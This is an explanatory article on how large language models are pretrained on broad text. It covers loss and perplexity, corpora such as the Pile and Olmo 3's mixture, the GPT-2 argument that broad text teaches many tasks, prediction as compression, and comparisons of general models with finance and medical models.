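# Training language models on broad general text and what they learn from it

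## How a network is trained on general text, and what the text contains

A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Developers of nearly all capable models first train the network to continue text from a corpus, a huge mixed collection of web pages, scientific papers, books, encyclopaedia articles and computer code. Training for the work users want, such as answering questions or repairing software, comes later and usually takes less computation. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models, attributes over 90% of the computation to the work done before the model becomes an assistant.

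Most of the computing goes into a stage in which the network's only task is to predict the next piece of text. Through this task, it also develops skills in arithmetic, translation and programming. Researchers still disagree about why this happens and how much of it can be predicted in advance.

### Predicting the next token

A network reads and predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before training, developers fix a list of allowed tokens and a rule for splitting text into them. The list for A.X K1, a Korean model, has 163,840 tokens, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

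To predict the last word of "The capital of Peru is Lima", the network receives the first five words as tokens and computes a probability for every entry on the list. The probabilities add up to one. With random starting weights they are nearly equal, so "Lima" gets about 1 in 163,840. Partway through training it might get 1 in 10.

The loss measures how badly the prediction did. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

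loss = −log₂ p(next token | all tokens before it)

If the network gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 3.32 bits, and at 0.8 it is 0.32 bits. The untrained network starts at about 17.3 bits. The loss would reach zero only at a probability of 1, which would be a mistake here because many real sentences continue "The capital of Peru is" with "home to" or "located".

An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on the right token's score equals one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.9 when "Lima" has a probability of 0.1 and 0.2 when it has a probability of 0.8. Text that the network already predicts well therefore barely changes the weights. Raising the probability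 from 0.1 to 0.8 takes many steps, and other sentences contribute to them because every prediction uses the same weights.

Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that comes next. An article of 1,000 tokens yields 999 predictions. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss of a document as the sum of −log p over all its positions, and the aim of training as finding the weights that minimize this loss on average over the corpus. In practice, the program updates the weights once per batch of text. For the smaller version of Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights, a batch held about 4 million tokens and the whole run 5.93 trillion, or roughly 1.4 million updates.

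Researchers often restate the loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A loss of 3.32 bits is a perplexity of 10, the same uncertainty as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.32 bits is a perplexity of 1.25. For a longer text, they average the losses before converting, so a text with just those two predictions has a mean loss of 1.82 bits and a perplexity of about 3.5.

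Neither figure allows a fair comparison between models with different token lists, since longer tokens mean fewer and harder guesses. For this reason, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, preferred bits per byte, which is the total loss over a text in bits divided by the text's length in bytes. On their corpus, the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, produced 0.293 tokens per byte. At that rate, a loss of 2 nats per token (nats measure loss using natural logarithms instead of base 2) equals about 0.85 bits per byte.

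The long first stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because the corpus also contains lists of questions. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant or otherwise shape its behaviour. Fine-tuning is the broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Researchers test what a model has learned with downstream tasks, which are tasks other than the training objective, such as taking a school science exam, writing a program or reading a table.

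The border between pretraining and post-training has become blurry, because recent base models have usually been trained on a fair number of worked tasks before post-training begins. The Allen Institute followed Olmo 3's main run with 100 billion tokens that included maths problems, code problems and examples of following instructions, and still counted the result as the base model. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach in the later stages of training A.X K1's successor.

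### From single-domain text to trillions of tokens

Early neural language models mostly learned from a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia, or fiction. In 2019 OpenAI assembled WebText from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The open research group EleutherAI later combined 22 sources into the Pile, an 825 GiB text dataset that it released to the public.

A general web crawl supplied only 18% of the Pile. Biomedical papers from PubMed Central made up 14%, books from the Books3 collection 12%, papers from the preprint server arXiv 9%, code from GitHub 7.6% and American court opinions 6%. Smaller shares came from patents, film subtitles, European Parliament proceedings, chat logs from Ubuntu operating system support channels, and Enron emails obtained by investigators. English Wikipedia made up 1.5%, even though Gao and colleagues included it three times in each pass over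 the corpus.

The Pile's creators chose sources for specific reasons. They added code from GitHub in the hope of improving on OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write plausible code although nobody had deliberately gathered code for its training. They included books to help models learn long-range context, and a set of mathematical problems because large models were bad at mathematics. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Jurassic-1 among the models trained on the dataset. It also records that Books3 came from the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing tracker.

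The Pile contains about 260 billion tokens when counted with GPT-2's token list. Marin, an open project for building language models, started its most recent large training run from an open collection of 152 datasets, with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). That is nearly a hundred times as many tokens as the Pile, though the ratio is rough because Marin uses a different token list. Most of the text comes from a few datasets by the Allen Institute, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European Union project, which draw on the same few public archives, chiefly of web pages and software. The collection also includes many small datasets, such as library books, competition mathematics and illustrations written as code.

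The Marin team then processes the collection in steps. The first, deduplication, removes 2.33 billion documents containing 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8% of the tokens. The share is probably low because the makers of the big datasets had already deduplicated them. (Held writes in a diagram caption that deduplication removes "most tokens", which is inconsistent with his own figures.)

Next the team removes the answers to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A model that has read the answers would score well without having the skill. The program removes every document that contains an exact match of 13 consecutive words, which eliminates another 13.66 billion tokens. This check is crude because it misses benchmark questions that somebody has paraphrased, for example on a forum. But some check is necessary because labels in open data are unreliable. Held warns that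 a file named "train" may contain the test set of an existing benchmark.

Two programs sort the remaining documents into 200 buckets. One assigns each document to one of 40 topics, and the other assigns it to one of five quality bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. The team used about a thousand small training runs to help choose how often to draw from each bucket. The 25 trillion tokens are therefore the text available for training, and the team decided separately on the data mixture, meaning the share of training tokens from each kind of source.

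Even an open corpus like this changes over time. Marin downloads each dataset from its original maker instead of republishing it, so when a programmer asks Hugging Face to remove their code, it also disappears from later copies of Marin's collection. Held accepts that this means nobody can rebuild the corpus exactly.

### How much is encyclopaedia, science and code

Published data mixtures differ widely. The table compares Olmo 3 with its predecessor, documented in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and with the first stage of A.X K1.

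| Mixture | Tokens | Web pages | Scientific papers | Code | Encyclopaedic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, January 2025 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*) | 3.9 trillion | over 95% | about 1.5% | about 2.1% | about 0.1% |
| Olmo 3, December 2025 (*Olmo 3*) | 5.9 trillion | 76.1% | 14.4% | 6.9% | 0.04% |
| A.X K1, January 2026 (SK Telecom) | 7 trillion | 53.4% | 0.7% | 17.1% | 14.8% |

The OLMo 2 shares are divisions of its token counts, and its figure for papers leaves out a separate arXiv set.

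Wikipedia is tiny compared with a training corpus of trillions of tokens. The Allen Institute's whole stock of English Wikipedia and Wikibooks came to 3.69 billion tokens. The 14.8% encyclopaedia share for A.X K1 therefore looks odd, because it amounts to about a trillion tokens, some 280 times that stock, and other languages could not plausibly make up the difference alone. SK Telecom says it had a language model rephrase Korean web pages, with prompts that included Wikipedia and question-and-answer formats, so a good part of the "encyclopaedia" may be machine-written text in an encyclopaedic style.

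There is no standard mix of training text, and the shares of academic papers and code also vary widely. For A.X K2, later the same year, SK Telecom gave papers 16.7% of the first stage, about 25 times their share in the earlier version, and halved code to 8.6%. This comparison assumes that the company defined its categories the same way both times.

### A selection, and partly an accident

Language models train on a small and peculiar selection of the text on the internet. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Blocklists and rules about length, odd symbols, repetition and language (English only) cut these to 38.8 billion. Deduplication left 9.7 billion, and the final mixture drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents. Many of the lost documents were copies from repeated crawls of the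 same page, so the loss of distinct writing is much smaller than that ratio implies, though still large.

Some of the selection is deliberate, like the preference for English, but some is a side effect of the software used to process web pages. Web pages arrive as HTML, full of menus and layout instructions, and a program called an extractor has to pull out the readable text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three popular extractors over the same raw pages and put each result through the same filtering and deduplication. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. Whether the other 61% entered the corpus depended on which extractor the developer used.

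Some of that disagreement is noise, because deduplication picks more or less arbitrarily which of two near-copies to keep. Li and colleagues pooled the pages from all three extractors, with a looser quality filter for two of them, and got up to 71% more tokens than the usual single extractor gave. To check for near-copies, they deduplicated the pool again, which lowered the gain to 58%, so most of the extra pages were different. Models did about as well on standard language benchmarks whichever extractor had supplied their text, which helps explain why developers had treated the choice as a detail.

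The choice of extractor mattered a lot on other tests. jusText tends to drop tables, while resiliparse keeps their cells. When Li and colleagues added web pages rich in tables to the training data and asked the resulting models questions about tables, the model trained on jusText's output scored 1.6% and the one trained on resiliparse's scored 11.9%. Gao and colleagues used jusText for the web portion of the Pile, and the Allen Institute used resiliparse for Olmo 3. Both took web pages from Common Crawl, but the Pile's web portion probably lost most of its tables, which readers couldn't tell from the source's name alone.

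### What developers disclose

Most descriptions of training data offer less than that. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 pretraining requirements from an existing transparency index. The average release met 8.9 of them. Developers adequately reported the size of the corpus for 37 releases, but the share of each subject domain for only three and the share of each language for only two. They did not adequately report the overlap between training text and test questions for any release.

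Releases where developers published only the weights scored 5.2 on average, and developers did not adequately describe the domains for any of these 27 releases. Releases where they also published data and code averaged 16.1, partly because publishing data earns points. Disclosure did not improve with time. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases of a model family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta named the sources and their proportions for its first Llama model, but gave only broad categories for Llama 3.1.

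These scores have some limitations. A zero means that the documents fell short of a strict requirement, but they can still contain useful partial information. A language model did the first round of scoring. Both researchers checked everything, but the second worked from the existing records. The sample also favours well-documented models, because a release generally needed a technical report to be included, and it contains no closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

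When a model with an undisclosed training corpus passes a chemistry exam, outside researchers cannot tell whether the exam was in the corpus, or how much chemistry was. Knowing that the corpus had 15 trillion tokens doesn't answer either question. Even open data can cause confusion. The shares that Yamaguchi and colleagues list for Olmo 3 match a trial mixture of 150 billion tokens, which differs slightly from the one used in the final run. To connect a skill to the text behind it, researchers have to work with the minority of models whose corpora are open, or train new ones, which are usually small. Applying the results to the strongest commercial models requires extrapolation.

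## The argument that broad text teaches many tasks

Predicting the next token can teach a network to translate, even though nobody asks it to. The best-known explanation comes from the paper that introduced GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (February 2019). In it, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that varied text already contains examples of many language tasks, and that a good enough predictor would have to learn those tasks to predict the text.

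### From labelled tasks to ordinary text

At the time, researchers usually built a language system by collecting correct examples of one task, such as questions with their answers, and training a network to imitate them. These systems did well on test examples from the same source but often failed when the wording or subject changed a little. Radford and colleagues suspected that training on one task in one domain was a major cause. They cited erratic captioning and reading-comprehension systems as evidence of these failures but ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

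Training on many labelled tasks at once was the obvious remedy, but it was hard to scale. The two most ambitious attempts had combined 10 and 17 dataset-objective pairs. Radford and colleagues counted each pair as one example from which a system could learn what tasks are like. Machine-learning systems typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize, so researchers might have to build that many labelled datasets.

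In mathematical terms, a system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system may have to translate, summarize or judge the tone of the same sentence, so it must estimate p(output | input, task). Some earlier systems supplied the task through the design of the network, for example with separate components for separate tasks. But language can also state the task. A translation exercise then becomes one sequence of tokens: the instruction "translate to french", an English text and a French text. The loss over that sequence splits into three parts:

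loss = −log₂ p(task) − log₂ p(input | task) − log₂ p(output | input, task)

Ordinary supervised training minimizes only the last part, while a language model trains on all three. If the model's probabilities match the true ones at every position, each part is as small as it can be, including the last, so the best possible predictor of the whole sequence is also the best possible translator of these exercises. Radford and colleagues called this setting "slightly toy" and admitted that real web text is much messier.

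Radford and colleagues claimed that ordinary web text is full of tasks that nobody labelled. For example, journalists quote foreign politicians and translate the quotes, and people on forums answer questions. They speculated that a model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. They also favored training on broad text because more kinds of text should contain demonstrations of more kinds of task.

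### French phrases on English web pages

As evidence, Radford and colleagues printed six passages from their corpus in which a writer gives something in both French and English. One passage has "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", then "translated to English", then "Patented without government warranty".

Suppose a model predicts English text well but has learned no French. Many words could follow "Patented without", so the model might give "government" a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a loss of about 10 bits. A model that connects "government" with "Gouvernement" might give the word a probability of 1 in 2, for a loss of 1 bit. These probabilities are invented for illustration. Training shifts the weights toward whatever produced the better prediction. The last word, "warranty", is harder to predict even for a good translator, because "guarantee" would be just as correct.

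A model could get the same reduction in loss without knowing any French, because the French and English words for "government" look alike. Spelling doesn't help in another passage, which translates "Mentez mentez" as "Lie lie". The model could also memorize each pair of phrases, but that lowers the loss only when the same pair appears again, whereas knowing that "mentez" means "lie" lowers it in every passage that uses the word. Learning to translate therefore lowers the loss more over a large corpus, although the model may still learn the shortcuts first.

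The passages also contain mistakes. One gives the ungrammatical "As-tu aller au cinéma?" as the French for "Did you go to the movies?" The best possible predictor of web text would reproduce such errors wherever writers tend to make them. So the argument implies that a model will do tasks the way people do them on the web, which may not be the correct way.

### The test on WebText

For WebText, OpenAI collected the pages behind 45 million Reddit links with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. After deduplication and cleaning, the version used for GPT-2 had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text. Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia, because many tests draw on it, and filtered out non-English pages. They trained four models with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.54 billion weights. The name GPT-2 originally referred to the largest.

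They then measured how well the models predicted text from eight existing datasets, without training on any of them. In a zero-shot test like this, the model gets no fine-tuning for the task and no worked example of it. GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of the eight. The table gives the perplexities for five datasets (lower is better).

| Dataset | Text | Previous best | Smallest model | GPT-2 |
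|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | last words of long passages | 99.8 | 35.1 | 8.6 |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles | 39.1 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| Penn Treebank | news | 46.5 | 65.9 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles | 18.3 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word | news, in shuffled sentences | 21.8 | 75.2 | 42.2 |

The largest gain was on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use context from much earlier in a passage. GPT-2 also improved a lot on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which have only 1 to 2 million tokens of text for training specialized models. It did worse than the record on One Billion Word, with nearly twice the perplexity. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being the largest of those tested and to its sentences being shuffled, which destroys any longer context. The narrow win on WikiText-103 may be partly due to formatting. Before scoring, the researchers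 used small programs to undo oddities such as detached punctuation, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, more than the winning margin of 0.8.

Copying from the training text explains little of these scores. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in the test sets also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% in the datasets' own training portions. When Radford and colleagues excluded every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with WebText, accuracy at guessing the last word fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

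All eight datasets test prediction, which is what the models were trained to do, so the claim about tasks needs other evidence. The results on other tasks were much weaker. On CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents, GPT-2 scored 55 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples, but the best supervised system was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 also often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

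To get summaries from GPT-2, researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after news articles. The summaries scored 21.4 on a standard overlap measure, compared with 15.0 without the hint and 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. The hint did not make GPT-2 a useful summarizer, but it clearly changed what the model did, which supports the idea that ordinary language can state a task.

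GPT-2's ability to translate surprised Radford and colleagues because they had tried to filter out foreign-language pages. A language detector found only about 10 MB of French in WebText, roughly one part in 4,000. Earlier work on translation without labelled pairs had commonly used about 500 times as much. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU (a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations), slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, helped by its strong English. The best system trained without labelled translations scored 33.5. The prompt included example translations, so these tests were not strictly zero-shot.

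In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2 and acknowledged that it scored below specialized systems on tasks such as question answering and translation. OpenAI expected the scores to rise with more computing and data because these tasks are a subset of language modelling.

### Taking the translations away

Showing that the accidental demonstrations caused GPT-2's ability to translate requires training a comparable model without them. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) reports this experiment on small versions of Google's PaLM model. Documents containing translation pairs made up only 0.5% of the training data, but had an outsized effect on the translation quality of a model with 1 billion weights.

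*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests translation pairs separately from other text that mixes languages. Removing all bilingual documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the parallel documents, which contain a text and its translation, raised it to 20.2, although they made up just 10–17% of the bilingual material. Restoring documents that switch between languages without translating, which made up 72%, raised it only to 12.4.

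When asked to translate into German, models trained without parallel documents produced German less than half the time, compared with nearly 90% for models that had seen them. When they did write German, their translations were also worse. The parallel documents therefore seem to have helped the models both recognize the task and do it, as Radford and colleagues had speculated.

The model also has to keep seeing examples of a task throughout training. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) tested a model that saw all its parallel text at the start of training. The model learned to translate between English and Chinese, then lost the ability completely once the parallel text ran out. The argument about the best possible predictor doesn't account for the order of the text, but a real model can forget what it learned earlier in training.

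### What a good average leaves open

Radford and colleagues acknowledged the biggest gap in this argument. Even if the best possible predictor can do every task in the corpus, training may not produce a model close to it. In their preliminary experiments with cleanly formatted exercises, sufficiently large models learned several tasks by predicting text, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. The difference should be larger on web text, where few of the tokens in a batch belong to any particular task.

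A model with few weights has to use them where they lower the loss most, which is usually on common words and phrases. Rare skills have little effect on the average loss. For example, if a model did worse on WebText's French by one bit per byte, a large error, its average loss over the corpus would rise by only 0.00025 bits per byte. By comparison, the two largest GPT-2 models differed by 0.04 bits per byte on one Wikipedia test. A small model may therefore never learn rare tasks that a larger one does. On factual questions, the smallest GPT-2 model got no more than 1% right, which is the score for always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The largest got 4.1%.

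Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, turned this worry into a formula. They considered tasks that a model can solve by completing a sentence. To judge a film review, for example, one adds "This movie is" and compares the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". For such tasks they proved that

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

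Here ε is the gap, in nats, between the model's average loss and the lowest possible loss. τ is the classification loss that would remain even with perfect predictions, B limits how heavily the classifier can weigh any one word, and γ is the share of the corpus that resembles the task's text.

With ε at 0.01 and B at 1, the square root is 0.14 if the whole corpus resembles the task and 4.5 if only a thousandth of it does. At 4.5 the guarantee is worthless, because a classifier that ignores the review can already achieve a loss of 1 on one of the measures the theorem covers. The bound grows because all of the model's excess loss could fall on that thousandth of the text, where it would be 1,000 times the average. This is a worst case, and Saunshi and colleagues expected real errors to be spread more evenly. The basic idea held up when they tested it on film reviews. A simple classifier using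 GPT-2's probabilities for at most 30 words got 82.6% right, compared with 91.4% after fine-tuning.

Models with nearly the same pre-training loss can still perform differently on downstream tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, then trained models until the models' loss was close to that minimum. Larger models scored better on downstream tasks than smaller ones at nearly the same loss, and scores kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

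This is less of a problem for the GPT-2 argument than it first appears. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models or trained a classifier on the models' internal signals, whereas the GPT-2 argument is about prompting. Two models that give the same probabilities for every text would also give the same answers to a prompt, even if they differed internally. Liu and colleagues also trained their models to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token, and no model trained on real text gets close enough to the minimum loss to repeat the test.

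### Why breadth was also convenient

Developers had practical reasons to like this approach. Unlabelled text is plentiful, whereas people had to collect more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs by hand for CoQA alone. Radford and colleagues also considered learning through dialogue, but that requires someone to talk to, while the internet's text already existed.

A broad corpus also lets developers avoid choosing tasks beforehand. Other researchers had improved their results on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning, by training on the Common Crawl pages most similar to it. Radford and colleagues called this pragmatic but declined to do the same because they didn't want to make assumptions about future tasks. They instead selected pages that Reddit users had approved of, which still favours whatever those users like. How the resulting models compare with specialized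 ones has to be tested. Developers have also stopped relying only on demonstrations that happen to occur in the text. For example, the Allen Institute added worked problems near the end of Olmo 3's pretraining.

### Prediction as compression

Another argument for next-token prediction comes from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how any model that assigns probabilities to text can also compress it without losing anything, using a method called arithmetic coding.

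The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides that slice in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. If the text has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the final slice is 0.08 wide. The program then stores a binary number that identifies this slice. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

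Narrower slices need longer numbers. A slice of width 0.08 corresponds to −log₂ 0.08, or 3.64 bits, which is the sum of the two tokens' losses (3.32 and 0.32). Rounding up and adding one bit gives a 5-bit code. This overhead never exceeds 2 bits for the whole text, whatever its length, so minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the size of the compressed file.

Compression shows how general a model's predictions are, because any data can be compressed. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, on a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. It shrank the images to 48.0% of their size and the speech to 21.0%, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). PNG, a format designed for images, shrank the images to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC shrank the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's weights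 stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the patterns from the data it was compressing. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images, but they were also thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla, so the breadth of Chinchilla's training text may not explain the difference.

These figures exclude the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, so counting them makes the compressed version of a gigabyte of data about 140 times larger than the original. A model of that size saves space overall only when it compresses terabytes of data.

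Language models that compress text better also tend to score higher on tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, had 31 public models compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. In each area, the correlation between average score and bits per character, where fewer bits mean better compression, was about −0.95. The study included only well-trained base models and limited the context to 1,900 tokens, so it provides little evidence about weak models or long documents. Better models also tend to be bigger and trained on more text, so the correlation cannot show that better compression caused the higher scores.

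A good predictor always gives a good compressor, but *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proved that the reverse holds only under certain conditions. Any efficient compressor that preserves order can be turned into an efficient predictor with no greater average loss. Preserving order means that if one text comes before another alphabetically, so does its code.

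Without that condition the result probably fails. Mazor and colleagues showed that if one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe, then some data has a perfect compressor but no good efficient predictor. For example, each document might be a long, random-looking string followed by the short key that a program used to generate it. A compressor can store only the key and regenerate the string, but a predictor reading from left to right reaches the string first and can do little better than chance.

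Compression also doesn't separate information a model can reuse from information it can't. A file of random passwords contains a lot of information in the usual technical sense, but a model can learn almost nothing reusable from it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proposed a separate measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final value. Random passwords score low because the loss soon stops falling. They found that presenting the same data in a different order could raise epiplexity and improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though the training loss got worse. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on a given task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it.

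*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that any compression depends on some regularity, but that the regularity can lie in the subject or merely in how people represent it. A model might predict chemistry papers well because it has learned how substances react or because it has learned how chemists write, and a low loss is compatible with either.

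## Broad and specialised models compared on the same tasks

A model trained on broad text may learn some finance or medicine and still do worse than a model trained mainly on those subjects. Banks, data companies and hospitals hold large collections of specialised text, and whether they should build their own models depends partly on how the two kinds of model compare. Most published comparisons use finished models that differ in many ways besides their training text, and only a few experiments change the text alone.

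### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) described a model with 50 billion weights that the financial data company Bloomberg built for its own business. They believed that general models could not replace specialised ones, because smaller models trained only on science or medicine had beaten larger general models in those fields. Bloomberg also needed the model to handle ordinary language, so they combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, over half of it from the Pile. They trained the model on 569 billion tokens of this mixture.

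The financial half was broader than it sounds. About 82% of it came from web pages on sites that Bloomberg chose for their financial content. 14 billion tokens came from company filings, and only 5 billion came from Bloomberg's own news and analysis.

Within months, OpenAI's general model GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on most of the tests given to both. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 at most 20 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The table compares its scores with those of BloombergGPT, the best of three earlier general models (GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM), and a small system trained on labelled examples of each task. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

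| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Best earlier general model | Small system trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 50 | 84 |
| Tone towards a particular company or topic (FiQA) | 88.1 | 75.1 | 53.1 | 87.1 |
| Commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 95.4 |
| Names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 82.7 |
| Chains of questions about financial reports (ConvFinQA) | 76.5 | 43.4 | 36.3 | 61.2 |

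GPT-4's biggest leads over BloombergGPT were in classifying the tone of financial news (35 points) and on ConvFinQA (33 points), which requires arithmetic on figures from company reports. BloombergGPT scored higher only at named-entity recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organisations in a text. That test had 98 samples, so a four-point lead is weak evidence that BloombergGPT is better at the task.

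The small systems won clearly on headlines and names, and also won at identifying how two named entities in a company filing are related, by 56.3 to 46.9. But these results are poor evidence for specialised pretraining. The headline winner was BERT, an early Google model pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and its advantage came from training on labelled headlines. The best system for names was a conditional random field, a statistical method older than today's language models. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements but 17.2 after training on a general dataset, so it depended heavily on training examples similar to the test data.

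The comparison of GPT-4 with BloombergGPT cannot isolate the effect of financial text. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, and Li and colleagues thought that greater size might explain its lead. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, while BloombergGPT was a base model. Li and colleagues expected this feedback to help more with answering questions than with labelling names. BloombergGPT's scores came from Bloomberg's own paper, so the prompts may have differed, and GPT-4 may have read some of the public test questions during training.

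Three models of BloombergGPT's own generation make a fairer comparison. BloombergGPT beat all three on four of the five tasks, by 1 to 22 points, even though one of them, BLOOM, had 176 billion weights. Training on financial text therefore probably helped. On most tasks, though, GPT-4 improved on those models by more than BloombergGPT did.

Finance was also an unlucky choice of specialty, because general web text is full of it. Garg, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scout*, had a language model classify 100,000 documents from a general web dataset and found that 12.9% were relevant to finance. At that rate, 4 trillion tokens of web pages would include about 516 billion tokens on finance, more than Bloomberg's entire financial collection. (This assumes that finance pages are of average length, and it counts any page on the subject, however poor.)

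### Medical models against newer general ones

Comparisons in medicine with more recent models have the same problem. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Medicine*) compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two specialised assistants for doctors. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In simulated health conversations, the best general model scored 88.0% and the specialised tools scored just over 60%.

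The result is disputed. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee of the first version accepted that general models might well score highly on standard tests, but thought the study's design and inferences were fundamentally flawed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports the opposite order, with experts rating OpenEvidence first on questions from real practice. Both studies compare finished products, which differ in their underlying models, post-training and perhaps the documents they look up while answering, so neither ranking provides much evidence about the effect of training on medical text.

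It is more informative to compare a medical model with the general model its developers started from. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Google's open model Gemma, scored about 17% higher than its base in relative terms. BioMed-R1-8B, another medical model, gained about 20%. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model from Alibaba with no medical tuning, had the highest average in the same tests. Medical training improved the older models by less than the field as a whole had improved in the meantime.

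*BRIDGE* (2025), which tests models on text from real clinical practice, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on research literature instead of patient records. But medical models scored higher on difficult cardiology and respiratory cases in *MEDSYN* (2026), averaging 64.1%, compared with 60.0% for proprietary models and 46.2% for general open models with about ten times as many weights. These cases were one of eight specialty groups, and with that many groups, medical models could lead in one by chance.

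The advantage of medical models seems to lie mostly in recall. *MedMeta* (2026) compared MedGemma and Gemma on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. When the models relied only on their training, language models acting as judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher. Neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference when the models received source material.

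Some of the gain from specialised training can also be style. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models further on German medical web pages and tested them at 18 points during training. The models reached 90% of their gain in a judge's preferences after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, but needed 3.5 billion to reach 90% of their gain on multiple-choice questions. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early while factual accuracy kept rising, so a model's answers can sound like a doctor's before they are much more accurate. The difference in speed was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), because only six models gave usable curves for both measures.

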